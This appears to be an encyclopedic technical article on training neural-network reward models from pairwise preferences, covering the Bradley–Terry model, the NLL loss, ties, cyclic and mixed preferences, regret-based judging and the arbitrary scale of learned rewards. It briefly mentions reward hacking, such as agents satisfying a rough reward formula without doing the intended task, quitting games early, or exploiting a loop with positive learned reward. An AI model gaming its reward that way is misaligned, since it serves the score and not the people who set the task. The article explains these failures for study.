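# Neural-network reward models trained on pairwise preferences

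## Learning a reward function from pairwise comparisons

A reward model is a learned function that scores behaviour, giving higher scores to behaviour that people prefer. Most reward models are neural networks, which are layers of simple arithmetic units. A computer adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit some data. Here the data are pairwise preferences, each recording which of two pieces of behaviour a person liked better. Once the network predicts these preferences well, a separate program learns to produce behaviour that scores highly. Engineers have used this procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to train simulated robots, video-game-playing programs and large language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT).

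The reward function is learned from human choices because people are bad at writing down what they want as a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. A formula for success would have to work from the robot's sensor readings, and a rough one often yields a robot that satisfies the formula without doing what the person wanted. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists such failures in simulated worlds, including agents that quit a game early because staying in it loses points.

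### The vocabulary, from one aircraft following another

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from rewards. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2023) applies it to a simulated fast jet. The paper's simplest task, Follow, can illustrate most of the terms used here. A reference jet flies straight and level at constant speed. The controlled jet starts out flying the opposite way, so it has to turn round, join the reference jet's path and stay on it. One attempt, or episode, lasts 20 steps of about a second each.

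The *agent* is the program that flies the second jet. At each step it receives the *state*, which here is 37 numbers giving the positions, attitudes, velocities and accelerations of both aircraft. It then outputs an *action*, four numbers that specify the demanded pitch, roll, yaw and thrust. Its *policy* is the rule that maps each state to either a single action or a probability distribution over actions. The simulator's physics then produces the next state, and a *reward function* assigns a number to the step.

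The whole run of 20 steps is a *trajectory*, and a stretch cut out of it, say steps 5 to 9, is a *segment*. The *return* of either is the sum of its rewards. (Many textbooks shrink later rewards by a discount factor before adding them up. The aircraft work does not.)

Raw states and actions make awkward inputs, so researchers often summarise each step in a *feature vector*, a list of quantities that might matter for the task. A step of Follow involves 78 raw numbers: the state before, the action and the state after. With the help of aerospace engineers, Bewley's group boiled these down to 30 named features, such as the distance between the jets, the g-force on the pilot and the "up error", the angle between the two aircraft's upward axes. If $\mathbf{x}_t$ is the feature vector at step $t$ and $R$ the reward function, the return of a trajectory $\xi$ with $T$ steps is

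$$G(\xi) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(\mathbf{x}_t).$$

For Follow, Bewley and colleagues wrote a reward function by hand. With $d$ for the distance between the jets, $c$ for their closing speed and $u$ for the up error, it comes to

$$R(\mathbf{x}) = -d - \frac{c}{20} - 10u.$$

Closing speed is negative when the jets are drawing together. Suppose at some step the distance is 60, the closing speed is −40 and the up error is 0.5. The reward is then −60 + 2 − 5, or −63. If one flight's 20 rewards add up to −900 and another's to −1,400, the first flight is better by this formula.

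Nothing in the task determines whether the weight on the up error should be 10 or 5. The three researchers spent several hours adjusting this formula and the formulas for two harder tasks until the resulting flights looked reasonable, and they regard the results as a few of many equally good alternatives. A pilot would probably not choose better weights, because much of a pilot's skill is tacit. Experts recognise good handling when they see it but cannot always explain why it is good.

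Reward learning therefore treats $R$ as unknown and tries to recover it from judgements of flights. In these experiments, a program called an *oracle* made the judgements in place of a pilot, using the hand-written formula, which the learner never saw. This allows an exact check of what the learner recovered, but the oracle's judgements are far more consistent than a person's.

### Why people compare instead of scoring

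A person could also convey what they want by demonstrating it or by rewarding the agent at each step. But some tasks, such as flying, have few experts to demonstrate them, and it is hard for anyone to demonstrate a gait for a robot whose body is nothing like a human's. Rewarding each step would require someone to watch all of the agent's experience, which may run to hundreds or thousands of hours.

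Scores out of ten for whole flights are hard to keep consistent, though they look more practical, because the judge must hold the scale in working memory and it drifts. A seven given in the morning does not mean the same as a seven given after forty bad landings. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022), a study in the same simulator, cites experiments in which people found relative judgements easier than absolute ones and varied less in making them. Comparisons also make it simpler to pool judgements from several experts, because the experts need not agree on a scoring system first.

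Christiano and colleagues found that comparisons were easier for people to give than numerical scores "in some domains", and equally useful for learning what people preferred. Contractors compared two clips, each one or two seconds long, and typically answered within three to five seconds.

The drawback of comparisons is that each answer carries very little information. A choice between two flights gives at most one bit, however long the flights are. Kaufmann and colleagues point to work showing that models trained on such labels are prone to causal confusion, meaning that they attach reward to something that merely accompanies good behaviour. In Follow, if every preferred flight also happened to use little thrust, a learner could not tell from the labels alone whether the judge cared about thrust or distance. Comparing is also hard when the two items start from very different conditions.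 A more fundamental problem, for which the survey cites psychological research, is that people often construct a preference while answering the question, so wording and order affect the answer. Comparisons reduce the problem of the drifting scale, but they do not guarantee that the underlying preference is stable.

*Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a review, distinguishes preferences between actions in the same state, between states, and between trajectories. Trajectory preferences are the most common, because an expert can watch the whole attempt and judge the outcome. But a single label comparing two 20-step trajectories doesn't identify which of the 40 steps decided the preference, so the learner has to work that out. Short segments are a compromise between single states and whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues found that people compared short clips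 nearly as fast as single states, and that the answers were much more useful. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier work that used whole trajectories, with less than ten times the human time.

### The preference graph

A preference dataset consists of a collection of trajectories and a list of preference labels. Each label records which of two trajectories the judge preferred. Bewley and colleagues represent the dataset as a directed graph, where each trajectory is a node and each label is an arrow from the less preferred trajectory to the more preferred one.

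The comparison graph is usually sparse. With $N$ trajectories there are $N(N-1)/2$ possible pairs, or 19,900 for the 200 flights in the main experiments. The oracle labelled 1,000 of them, about one in twenty. Each new flight was added to the graph by comparing it with a few earlier flights drawn at random.

A sparse graph can still hold a good deal of information, because one preference can be inferred from others. If one arrow runs from flight A to flight B and another from B to C, then C is probably better than A, even though nobody compared the two. A reward function that explains the existing arrows using the features distance and up error also gives scores to flights with no arrows. The agent needs these scores because it will keep producing flights that no judge has seen.

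Human judges also produce loops of preferences. Someone may prefer B to A, C to B and then A to C, perhaps because the differences were small or their attention wandered. No assignment of returns can satisfy all three labels, since each return would have to be higher than itself. The standard approach therefore assumes that the judge tends to prefer the option with the higher return but sometimes errs.

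People sometimes decline to choose. Christiano and colleagues let contractors mark two clips as equally good, which counted as half a preference for each, or as impossible to compare, in which case they dropped the pair. In the dataset described in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), subjects each judged 40 to 50 pairs of segments from a simulated delivery task and could answer "same" or "can't tell". After filtering, 1,812 preferences from 50 people remained. Kaufmann and colleagues report that other datasets range from tens of labels to millions.

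### Function classes and the baseline recipe

To get from the graph to a reward function, someone has to decide what sort of function to look for. A *function class* is the set of candidates from which training picks one. Three classes account for most of the work on flights like these:

- A linear function multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results.
- A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about single features, such as whether the altitude is below 50, and gives the same reward to every step that ends at the same leaf.
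- A neural network passes the features through several layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions, and so can fit far more complicated shapes, though a person can hardly read the result.

The choice limits what the learner can find, however good the labels are. The hand-written reward for Follow is linear in the 30 features, so a linear learner could in principle recover it exactly. In a second task, Chase, the jet must keep about 20 units from an erratic target and stay above a safe altitude. Its reward formula penalises distances above or below 20 and subtracts 100 whenever the altitude falls below 50. No set of weights on distance and altitude can reproduce this formula. A linear learner would need someone to supply "departure from 20" and "below 50" as features, which requires knowing much of the formula beforehand.

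In the baseline method, the network scores every step of both trajectories in each labelled pair, and adding up each trajectory's scores gives its predicted return. The Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between the two returns into a probability that the judge would choose as they did. The loss, a measure of error, is minus the logarithm of that probability, summed over labels, so a confident wrong prediction adds a lot to the loss. The computer draws a small random sample of labels, called a mini-batch, works out how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, and moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. It then repeats this with another mini-batch. As the agent produces new behaviour and the judge labels it, the updates continue on the enlarged dataset. Bewley and colleagues built their network baseline this way, with a round of updates after every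 flight.

### How the network became the default

The statistical method is about a century old. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone showed how to place items on a numerical scale using only judgements of which of two had more of some quality. Two years later the mathematician Ernst Zermelo published a method for rating chess players from unfinished tournaments. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed the same model in 1952, and it is now called the Bradley-Terry model. Chess's Elo ratings are closely related. The gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other, much as the gap in predicted return between two flights predicts how often a judge prefers one of them.

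A chess rating applies to only one player, however, and can't be used to score a new one. Reinforcement learning needs a score that extends to new behaviour, so the score must depend on features of that behaviour. Akrour and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011. Kaufmann and colleagues note that these first methods used comparisons to improve the policy directly. Researchers soon began fitting reward functions to preferences, and these functions were typically linear in hand-coded features. The problems were small. Christiano and colleagues describe predecessors that worked on continuous tasks with four degrees of freedom.

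"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) applied learning from pairwise comparisons to simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and to Atari video games, where the input is screen pixels rather than hand-chosen features such as distance. A deep network could learn a reward function directly from such inputs, using the same gradient methods as other deep networks. Deep reward models also suited language models, because text has no obvious short list of features either.

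The change was uneven, and four years later *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) still described the leading robotics methods as linear in hand-coded features, and said that suitable features were hard to design. Linear rewards remain in use. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill have a language model write the features as short programs, then learn one weight for each. They use a linear reward partly because it makes informative questions easier to choose. Since a human no longer has to design the features, some of the old objection no longer applies. The same paper calls the Bradley–Terry model "a standard assumption in RLHF" but says it can be limiting.

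Bewley and colleagues wrote in 2022 that neural networks were "the de facto standard" function class for reward models, and they repeated the phrase in the 2023 aircraft paper. They had no reason to favor networks, since in both papers they argue for trees as a more readable replacement and use networks as the baseline that trees have to match.

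## The negative log-likelihood loss on preferences

The baseline method trains a reward network by minimising the negative log-likelihood (NLL) loss, which measures how improbable the judge's choices are under the Bradley–Terry model.

### The preference probability

Let $G(\xi_A)$ and $G(\xi_B)$ be the returns that the network predicts for two trajectories. Following Bewley and colleagues, the probability that the judge prefers A is

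$$P(\xi_A \succ \xi_B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\dfrac{G(\xi_A) - G(\xi_B)}{\beta}\right)}.$$

The temperature $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how noisy the judge is. Equal returns give a probability of 0.5 at any temperature. With $\beta = 1$, returns of 2.0 and 1.2 differ by 0.8, and the probability for A is 0.69. The same gap gives 0.9997 at a temperature of 0.1 and 0.52 at 10. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing the temperature by ten, so most implementations fix $\beta$ at 1, and the network learns an arbitrary reward scale. Some papers use $\beta$ for the inverse of the temperature. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024), for example, uses it for confidence in the labels.

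One natural interpretation of the S-shaped logistic curve is that the judge perceives each trajectory's return plus a random error and picks whichever seems higher. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the chance of picking A is exactly the formula above, and the temperature is the spread of the errors. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley–Terry model this way, as a special case of a scheme in which every score is a random quantity. Thurstone's older model assumes normally distributed errors instead. Bewley and colleagues replaced Thurstone's model with Bradley–Terry's in one stage of fitting their reward trees and found little difference.

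### The loss and its gradient

For a set of labels $\mathcal{L}$, each recording that trajectory $\xi_w$ won against trajectory $\xi_l$, the loss is

$$\ell_{\text{NLL}} = \sum_{(w,l) \in \mathcal{L}} -\log P(\xi_w \succ \xi_l).$$

The label adds −log 0.69, or 0.37, to the loss if the judge prefers the trajectory with return 2.0 to the one with 1.2, and −log 0.31, or 1.17, if the judge prefers the other. A network that gives every choice a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of −log 0.5, or 0.69, which is a useful baseline. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

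To see what training does with one label, write $\Delta$ for the winner's return minus the loser's, divided by $\beta$, and $p$ for the probability given to the observed choice. The label's loss is $\log(1 + e^{-\Delta})$. Its derivative is

$$\frac{d\ell}{d\Delta} = -\frac{e^{-\Delta}}{1 + e^{-\Delta}} = -(1 - p).$$

Each return is a sum of step rewards, so the chain rule gives the gradient with respect to the network's weights $\theta$:

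$$\nabla_\theta \ell = -\frac{1-p}{\beta}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta R(\mathbf{x}_t^w) - \sum_t \nabla_\theta R(\mathbf{x}_t^l)\right].$$

Gradient descent moves the weights in the opposite direction, which raises rewards along the winner and lowers them along the loser. The update is scaled by $1 - p$, which is 0.31 in the example and would be 0.69 if the judge had chosen the other trajectory. Once the network predicts a label confidently and correctly, that label has almost no further effect.

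The factor $1 - p$ is the same for every step. A pilot may have preferred a flight because of one clean turn, but the gradient pushes up the predicted rewards of all 20 steps equally, including any clumsy ones. The network can tell good steps from bad ones only because similar steps occur in many trajectories.

Suppose the winning flight spends 12 steps close to the reference jet and 8 far from it, while the losing flight spends 5 close and 15 far. Suppose the reward function has only two numbers, one for close steps and one for far steps. Training on this pair pushes the number for close steps up 12 times and down 5 times, a net 7 up. It pushes the number for far steps up 8 times and down 15 times, a net 7 down. The reward for the winner's far steps therefore falls, because they share a number with the loser's far steps. If each of the 40 steps had its own number, the rewards for all the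 winner's steps would rise together, and the label would give no information about which of them were good. A neural network lies between these extremes because it uses the same weights for every step and tends to give similar rewards to steps with similar features.

### Confident errors

Suppose the network's predicted return for the preferred trajectory is 6 lower than for the other. The network then gives the judge's choice a probability of about 1 in 400, and the loss is 6.0. The gradient of the loss with respect to the difference in returns has a magnitude of 0.998, close to its maximum of 1. If the judge clicked the wrong button, training on this comparison will push the network strongly toward the wrong ranking.

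Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. Half of the random answers favour each side, so the corrected probability is

$$P' = 0.9P + 0.05.$$

The correction assumes that people make mistakes at a roughly constant rate, however obvious the right answer is. Under the uncorrected formula, the predicted probability of a mistake approaches zero as the reward gap grows. The correction raises the probability of the surprising choice from 0.0025 to 0.052 and cuts its loss from 6.0 to about 2.95. The loss on any one label can no longer exceed −log 0.05, or about 3.0.

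The effect on the gradient is larger still. The pull becomes $0.9p(1-p)/(0.9p + 0.05)$, which is only 0.04 at a gap of −6. In the ordinary case of returns 2.0 and 1.2, it barely changes, from 0.31 to 0.29. The pull peaks at about 0.63, when the network is wrong by about 1.5, and fades for larger errors. This is appropriate if the label was a mistake. But if the judge was right and the network is badly wrong about that kind of behaviour, the label hardly corrects it, and the correction has to come from comparisons with smaller gaps.

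### Ties, missing answers and the 0-1 loss

To let a tie count as half a preference for each clip, let $\mu$ be the share of the label that goes to A. The loss on one comparison is then

$$-\mu \log P(\xi_A \succ \xi_B) - (1-\mu)\log P(\xi_B \succ \xi_A),$$

and the pull on A's return is $\mu - P(\xi_A \succ \xi_B)$. For a tie between returns of 2.0 and 1.2 this is 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, which draws the two returns together. The loss on a tie is lowest when the returns are equal, and even then it is 0.69. A dataset with many ties therefore has a higher average loss, however good the network. Christiano and colleagues met this situation in Atari games with rare rewards, where two clips often both earned nothing and their simulated judge declared a tie. They thought such labels still informative as long as they were not too common.

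The half-and-half label is somewhat ad hoc, because the Bradley–Terry model gives ties no probability. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) describes two older extensions that allow ties. In Rao and Kupper's 1967 extension, A wins only if it clears a margin $\alpha$, so its win probability is the logistic function of $\Delta - \alpha$. The probability left over after both sides' wins goes to a tie. With equal returns and a margin of 0.5, each side wins 38% of the time and 24% of comparisons are ties. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) applies a Bradley–Terry model with ties to reward learning.

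Researchers usually discard "can't tell" answers, though *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* mentions that one could try to extract information from them. Discarding them is harmless if they are spread randomly across pairs, but if people give them mostly for one kind of pair, such as clips with very different starting conditions, there will be little data on that kind.

The obvious alternative to the NLL is the 0-1 loss, which counts mistakes. It adds 1 for each label whose observed choice had a probability of 0.5 or less, and 0 otherwise, so it treats a narrow miss and a confident error alike. Almost any small adjustment, such as raising the winner's return from 2.0 to 2.1, leaves the count unchanged. The gradient is therefore zero nearly everywhere, which makes the loss unusable for gradient descent. The NLL changes smoothly, and a low NLL also limits the number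 of mistakes, since each one adds at least 0.69 to the loss. Decision trees have no useful gradient anyway, so Bewley and colleagues could use the 0-1 loss directly, by trying many possible splits and keeping the one that removed the most errors.

### What the formula assumes about the judge

The NLL is a sensible loss to the extent that the Bradley–Terry formula describes the people giving the labels. The formula and the sum over labels rest on five premises:

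- A single number per trajectory captures everything that affects the judge's choice.
- The choice depends only on the difference between the two numbers.
- A trajectory's number is the plain sum of its step rewards.
- Once the returns are known, no label carries information about another.
- The same temperature applies to every judge and every comparison.

None of these is exactly true of people. What matters is how far the learned reward goes wrong when they fail.

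### Cyclic preferences

A single score cannot represent cyclic preferences, according to *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026). People's preferences are sometimes cyclic because different attributes matter most in different comparisons, according to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026). For example, a pilot might prefer A to B for smoothness, B to C for altitude, and C to A for how close the jets flew.

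A group's majority preferences can form a cycle even if each member is perfectly consistent, a result known as the Condorcet paradox. Suppose three judges rank flights A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two judges then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three flights the same return and predicts 0.5 for each pair, with an average loss of 0.69. Predicting the actual two-thirds majorities would reduce the loss to 0.64. Replacing the logistic curve with another does not help. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that some reward function can reproduce a set of preferences if and only if they are transitive, whatever the link between reward and choice.

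Loops in a dataset are weak evidence of cyclic preferences. If three flights are equally good and the judge chooses by coin flip, the three labels form a loop a quarter of the time, and the Bradley–Terry model accounts for this as noise. To tell noise from a true cycle, researchers would need repeated labels on the same pairs. Language-model datasets seldom have them because people typically compare any given response only once, as *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) observes. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes whether individuals have non-transitive preferences as a long-standing research question. A group's majority preferences can be cyclic even when each member's preferences are transitive, though how often this happens is an empirical question.

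Some researchers replace the score for each response with a score for each pair. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) trains a network that takes two responses and outputs a number that changes sign when they are swapped. Such a network can represent cyclic preferences, and it did so on datasets built to contain them, but that test doesn't measure how common cycles are in ordinary data. Without a score for each response, the agent has no reward to maximise. Nash learning therefore treats training as a game between two policies, each trained to produce responses that judges would prefer to the other's.

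### Differences in score and in attention

The formula gives the better flight a 0.69 probability of being chosen when the gap in returns is 0.8, whether both flights are terrible or both are excellent. This assumption can be tested. At temperature 1, the log-odds of choosing A over B equal the difference in their returns, so the log-odds around any loop, such as A to B to C and back to A, must add up to zero. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that a scalar reward can fit the choice probabilities exactly if and only if every loop passes this test, and that judges who pay more attention to some pairs than others will generally fail it.

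When the log odds for different pairs don't fit a single set of scores, a Bradley–Terry model can rank items in the wrong order even if nobody's preferences are cyclic. Suppose a judge would, on careful reflection, score A at 2.1, B at 2.0 and C at 0. The judge compares A with B and B with C carefully, but gives A against C a tenth of the attention, which shrinks the log odds for that pair from 2.1 to 0.21. B then beats C 88% of the time, while A beats C only 55% of the time. If each pair is compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks items by their total wins, so it puts B above A.

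Changing the network doesn't solve the problem because, as the same paper proves, many combinations of reward, attention and habit explain the data equally well without further restrictions. Passing the loop test doesn't rule out the problem either. If judges habitually favour concise answers, a scalar score can represent that habit perfectly, and training will then treat it as part of what people want.

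### Recency and the sum over time

If one clip has four steps with rewards −3, −1, 1 and 3, and another has the same steps in reverse order, both returns are 0, so the predicted probability of preferring either clip is 0.5. A judge who mostly remembers the end would nearly always choose the first clip, which ends well. Any reward function of individual steps gives 0.5 on this pair, because both clips contain the same steps.

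Christiano and colleagues note that leaving out discounting assumes the judge doesn't care when things happen, and that it would also be reasonable to use discounting or infer the person's own discount function. Their clips were short, so judges had little chance to forget what they saw. Forgetting is likely to be a bigger problem with long trajectories.

Another remedy is to let the reward depend on what came before. For Atari, Christiano and colleagues gave their network the last four observations, and they suggest a recurrent network, which carries memory from step to step, where more history is needed. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) assumes that the judge watches the steps in sequence and accumulates hidden information that affects how they judge later steps. *Preference Transformer* (2023) replaces the plain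 sum with a weighted sum of history-dependent rewards, so that a few critical moments can decide the comparison. Both describe a person watching a clip more faithfully, but a designer may not want the agent to inherit everything they describe. A judge might put more weight on the end of a flight because the last seconds of the landing matter most, or by mistake because they have forgotten the first half, and the preference labels would look the same in both cases.

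### Regret in place of summed reward

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* makes a more basic objection to summed reward. In one example, an agent has to reach a goal on a grid where every move has a reward of −1. One segment shows two moves towards the goal and another shows two moves away from it. Both have a return of −2, so the standard formula predicts no preference between them, though most people would presumably prefer the first. In a second example, one segment shows a car speeding towards a wall it can no longer avoid but has not yet hit, and another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first segment has the higher summed reward because only the scrape has incurred a penalty so far.

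The paper proposes that people judge a segment by its *regret*, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest return obtainable from state $s$ onwards. If actions have predictable results, a segment from state $s_0$ to state $s_T$ has regret

$$V^*(s_0) - \left(\sum_{t} r_t + V^*(s_T)\right).$$

A segment of two moves towards the goal has a regret of 0. A segment of two moves away from the goal has a regret of 4, because it wastes two moves and undoing them takes two more. The formula gives the better segment a probability of 0.98 when negative regret replaces the return.

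The researchers tested the idea on the 1,812 human preferences from their delivery task. They had taught the subjects the true reward as amounts of money, so they could compare the two models directly after fitting one scale factor for each. Average loss on held-out labels was 0.62 for summed reward, 0.57 for regret and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 0.54, 0.57 and 0.50 for the answer a person actually gave. Regret describes the preferences better, but neither model predicts individual answers well. Part of the remaining loss is unavoidable, because the loss on a tie can't go below 0.69.

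With about 18 to 90 labels, the regret model produced near-optimal behaviour more often than the summed-reward model, and with about 180 or more, both always did. The researchers had also collected a second batch of comparisons solely to help the summed-reward model, which did worse than acting at random without them.

The regret model has its own weakness because it requires the judge to recognise the best behaviour. The researchers acknowledge that this is less realistic where people lack expertise. Regret also takes a lot of computation, because $V^*$ changes whenever the reward function does. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a model between the two, in which the judge only needs to understand what would follow from the policy shown.

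Regret and summed reward give identical preferences over whole episodes that start in the same state and have predictable outcomes. For this reason, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used full trajectories when simulating human judges. The objection therefore applies mainly to short clips, which Christiano and colleagues used.

Yet the standard recipe worked on short clips. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. A segment's regret is a sum over steps, where each step contributes the amount its action loses compared with the best action. The NLL procedure fits whatever per-step quantity best explains the labels, so if people judge by regret, the network learns the negative of each step's regret, which engineers then treat as a reward. This works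 well because the best action in every state gets 0 and all others get less, so an agent that maximises this quantity behaves optimally and can tell from the immediate reward which action is best.

This holds only if the network learns the quantity accurately. If its highest value in some state is above 0, a loop may have a positive total, and the agent can gain by repeating it. Knox and colleagues conclude that the mistaken interpretation does little harm once this problem is addressed, but that choosing the action with the highest learned value would be easier.

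One can also influence people to judge more as the formula assumes. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried showing people each segment's summed reward or regret, training them to judge by one or the other, and rewording the question. Showing people these values worked well but requires already knowing the reward. Training also brought answers close to the chosen model, but the effect disappeared when subjects moved to a new task, perhaps because they were tired. Rewording the question had significant effects only for some models in some settings.

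### Mixed judges and dependent labels

Suppose 60 of 100 judges always prefer flight A to flight B, and the other 40 always prefer B. The loss is lowest when A's return is 0.41 higher than B's, which gives a probability of 0.6. A single judge who picks A 60% of the time produces the same fit, so the learned reward can't be used to tell a divided population from an uncertain one. An agent that maximises this reward will always choose A over B, as the 60 want. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that pairwise labels alone can't identify the types of judge behind them. Identifying them requires rankings of at least three items, which show which preferences go together in one person.

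Judges may also agree on what is good and differ only in how carefully they answer. Suppose one judge has a temperature of 0.5, another has a temperature of 4, and each gives half the labels. When the true gap is 2, their pooled answers match those of a single judge with a temperature of 1 and a gap of 1.4. When the true gap is 4, the matching gap is only 1.9. Pooling preserves the order but shrinks large differences. The 10% correction for random answers is a crude treatment of the same problem, which assumes one careful judge and one who answers at random.

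A richer model can represent disagreement by giving each item a distribution of scores. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, this distribution can have two peaks, one for each group of judges. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* criticizes an earlier method of this kind for averaging over judges separately for each item, which ignores that a person's leanings carry over from one label to the next.

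Summing the log-probabilities also assumes that the labels are independent, so 1,812 labels from 50 people count as 1,812 separate pieces of evidence. But a tired judge gives a run of careless answers, and a judge who strongly dislikes steep turns shows it in every comparison. If the formula is correct for each individual label, the fit still approaches the right scores as the number of judges grows. The main problem is overconfidence, especially when the same people's answers appear in both the training and the test data. A subtler dependence arises when judges know what their answers are for. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite findings that annotators who expect to shape a learning system sometimes override their own judgement to instil the norms they want it to have.

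### Whether the right order is enough

Many of these failures distort the size of reward differences more than their direction. Sun and colleagues argue that for language models this need not matter. The purpose of the reward model is to pick out good responses, and a learned reward $\hat{r}$ does that if it ranks every pair the same way as the true reward $r$:

$$\big(\hat{r}(y_1) - \hat{r}(y_2)\big)\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big) > 0.$$

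They call this *order consistency*. If a program generates ten responses and keeps the one with the highest score, any change to the scores that preserves their order leaves the choice unchanged.

Sun and colleagues assume little about judges. The chance of a correct label must rise from 0.5 towards 1 as the true difference in reward between the two responses grows, but the curve can have any shape. They prove that a model which agrees closely enough with such noisy labels must also mostly agree with the true order. The Bradley–Terry loss is therefore one option among several. A simpler one is to train an ordinary classifier to predict, from a single response, whether it won or lost its comparison, and to use the classifier's output as the score. They compared the two approaches in over 12,000 training runs on language data.

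The argument applies to choosing among finished responses, but it fails once outcomes are uncertain. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* gives an example in which a safe action earns 0 and a risky one earns either −10 or a prize, with equal chances. If the prize is 11, the risky action is worth 0.5 on average and the agent should take it, but if the prize is 9, it is worth −0.5 and the agent should not. The order of the three outcomes is the same in both cases, so a judge who never makes mistakes gives identical labels, and the learner can't find out which action is better. The learner can find out from a noisy Bradley–Terry judge, because how often the judge chooses each outcome depends on the size of the reward differences, which the NLL loss recovers.

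Minimizing the loss recovers reward gaps reliably only for close pairs. In the error bound that Sun and colleagues derive for neural Bradley–Terry models, the error in an estimated gap grows as $p(1-p)$ shrinks, where $p$ is the probability that the judge prefers the first item. That product is 0.25 for an evenly matched pair and 0.0025 at a gap of 6, where the judge almost never errs and it is hard to tell from the labels whether the gap is 6 or 8. Sun and colleagues recommend comparing items that are fairly close in reward.

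The size of reward gaps also matters in the usual way of training language models, where a penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point. Zhao derives the optimal policy under this penalty, which multiplies each response's original probability by exp(reward / penalty strength). If two responses start out equally likely and the penalty strength is 1, a reward gap of 1 gives odds of about 3 to 1, and a gap of 3 gives odds of about 20 to 1. Reward functions with these two gaps rank the responses the same way but produce noticeably different policies.

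The speed of learning also depends on the size of the differences in reward. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study the standard method, which nudges a policy towards outputs with higher reward. They prove a lower bound on the time this method takes to achieve a given improvement, and the bound grows as the variance of the reward across the policy's likely outputs shrinks. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the bound is ten times larger. For a simplified policy, they also prove that a reward model with a perfect ranking can make learning arbitrarily slower than one that ranks almost every pair wrongly, if the perfect one gives nearly equal scores to everything the policy is likely to produce.

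## The undetermined scale and zero point of a learned reward

Two reward functions can predict exactly the same preferences and still train different agents. The negative log-likelihood loss depends only on the difference between the two clips' returns, so adding 5 to the reward of every step doesn't change the loss when both clips have the same number of steps. Multiplying every reward does change the loss, but once a network orders every pair correctly, a larger multiplier always lowers it, so no finite scale minimizes it. The engineer has to choose a scale and a zero point by other means, and both choices can affect what the agent does.

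### Perfectly ordered data have no best scale

If a network already gives the higher return to the preferred trajectory in every labelled pair, doubling its outputs doubles every gap between returns, which raises the probability of every observed choice. Doubling a gap of 0.8 cuts the label's loss from 0.37 to 0.18, and a gap of 8 reduces it to 0.0003. The loss can get arbitrarily close to zero but never reaches it, a general property of logistic losses that *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* (2021) describes.

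Contradictory labels keep the best-fitting gap between two rewards finite. If a judge compares the same two flights four times and prefers A three times, the best gap is 1.10, which gives A a 0.75 probability of being preferred. A larger gap would increase the loss on the one dissenting label by more than it reduced the loss on the other three. So the scale of a fitted reward reflects how inconsistent the judge was.

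*Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) gives Ford's 1957 result for the simple case where each item has its own score instead of getting one from a network. A unique set of finite best scores exists if and only if the preference graph has a path along its arrows from every item to every other. A flight that wins all its comparisons breaks this condition because no arrow leads away from it, and the fit pushes its score towards infinity, as *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out. A perfectly consistent judge never creates a loop, so the graph cannot meet Ford's condition. The oracle in the main experiments of Bewley and colleagues was such a judge, since it always chose the flight with the higher return. The same problem arises with a network flexible enough to order all the training pairs.

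Assuming that the judge answers at random 10% of the time keeps the loss on a label above −log 0.95, or about 0.05, but widening a correct reward gap still lowers the loss.

In practice the outputs don't become extremely large, because they grow slowly. For a correctly ordered label, the gradient of the loss with respect to the gap $\Delta$ has size $1-p$, which shrinks roughly as $e^{-\Delta}$ as the gap widens. For a linear model with one label, plain gradient descent must run for about ten times as many steps to widen the gap by another 2.3. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) that the relative sizes of a linear model's weights converge while their overall size keeps growing. The weights approach the direction that makes the smallest gap as large as possible for weights of a given size. The result covers deep networks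 only in a restricted setting.

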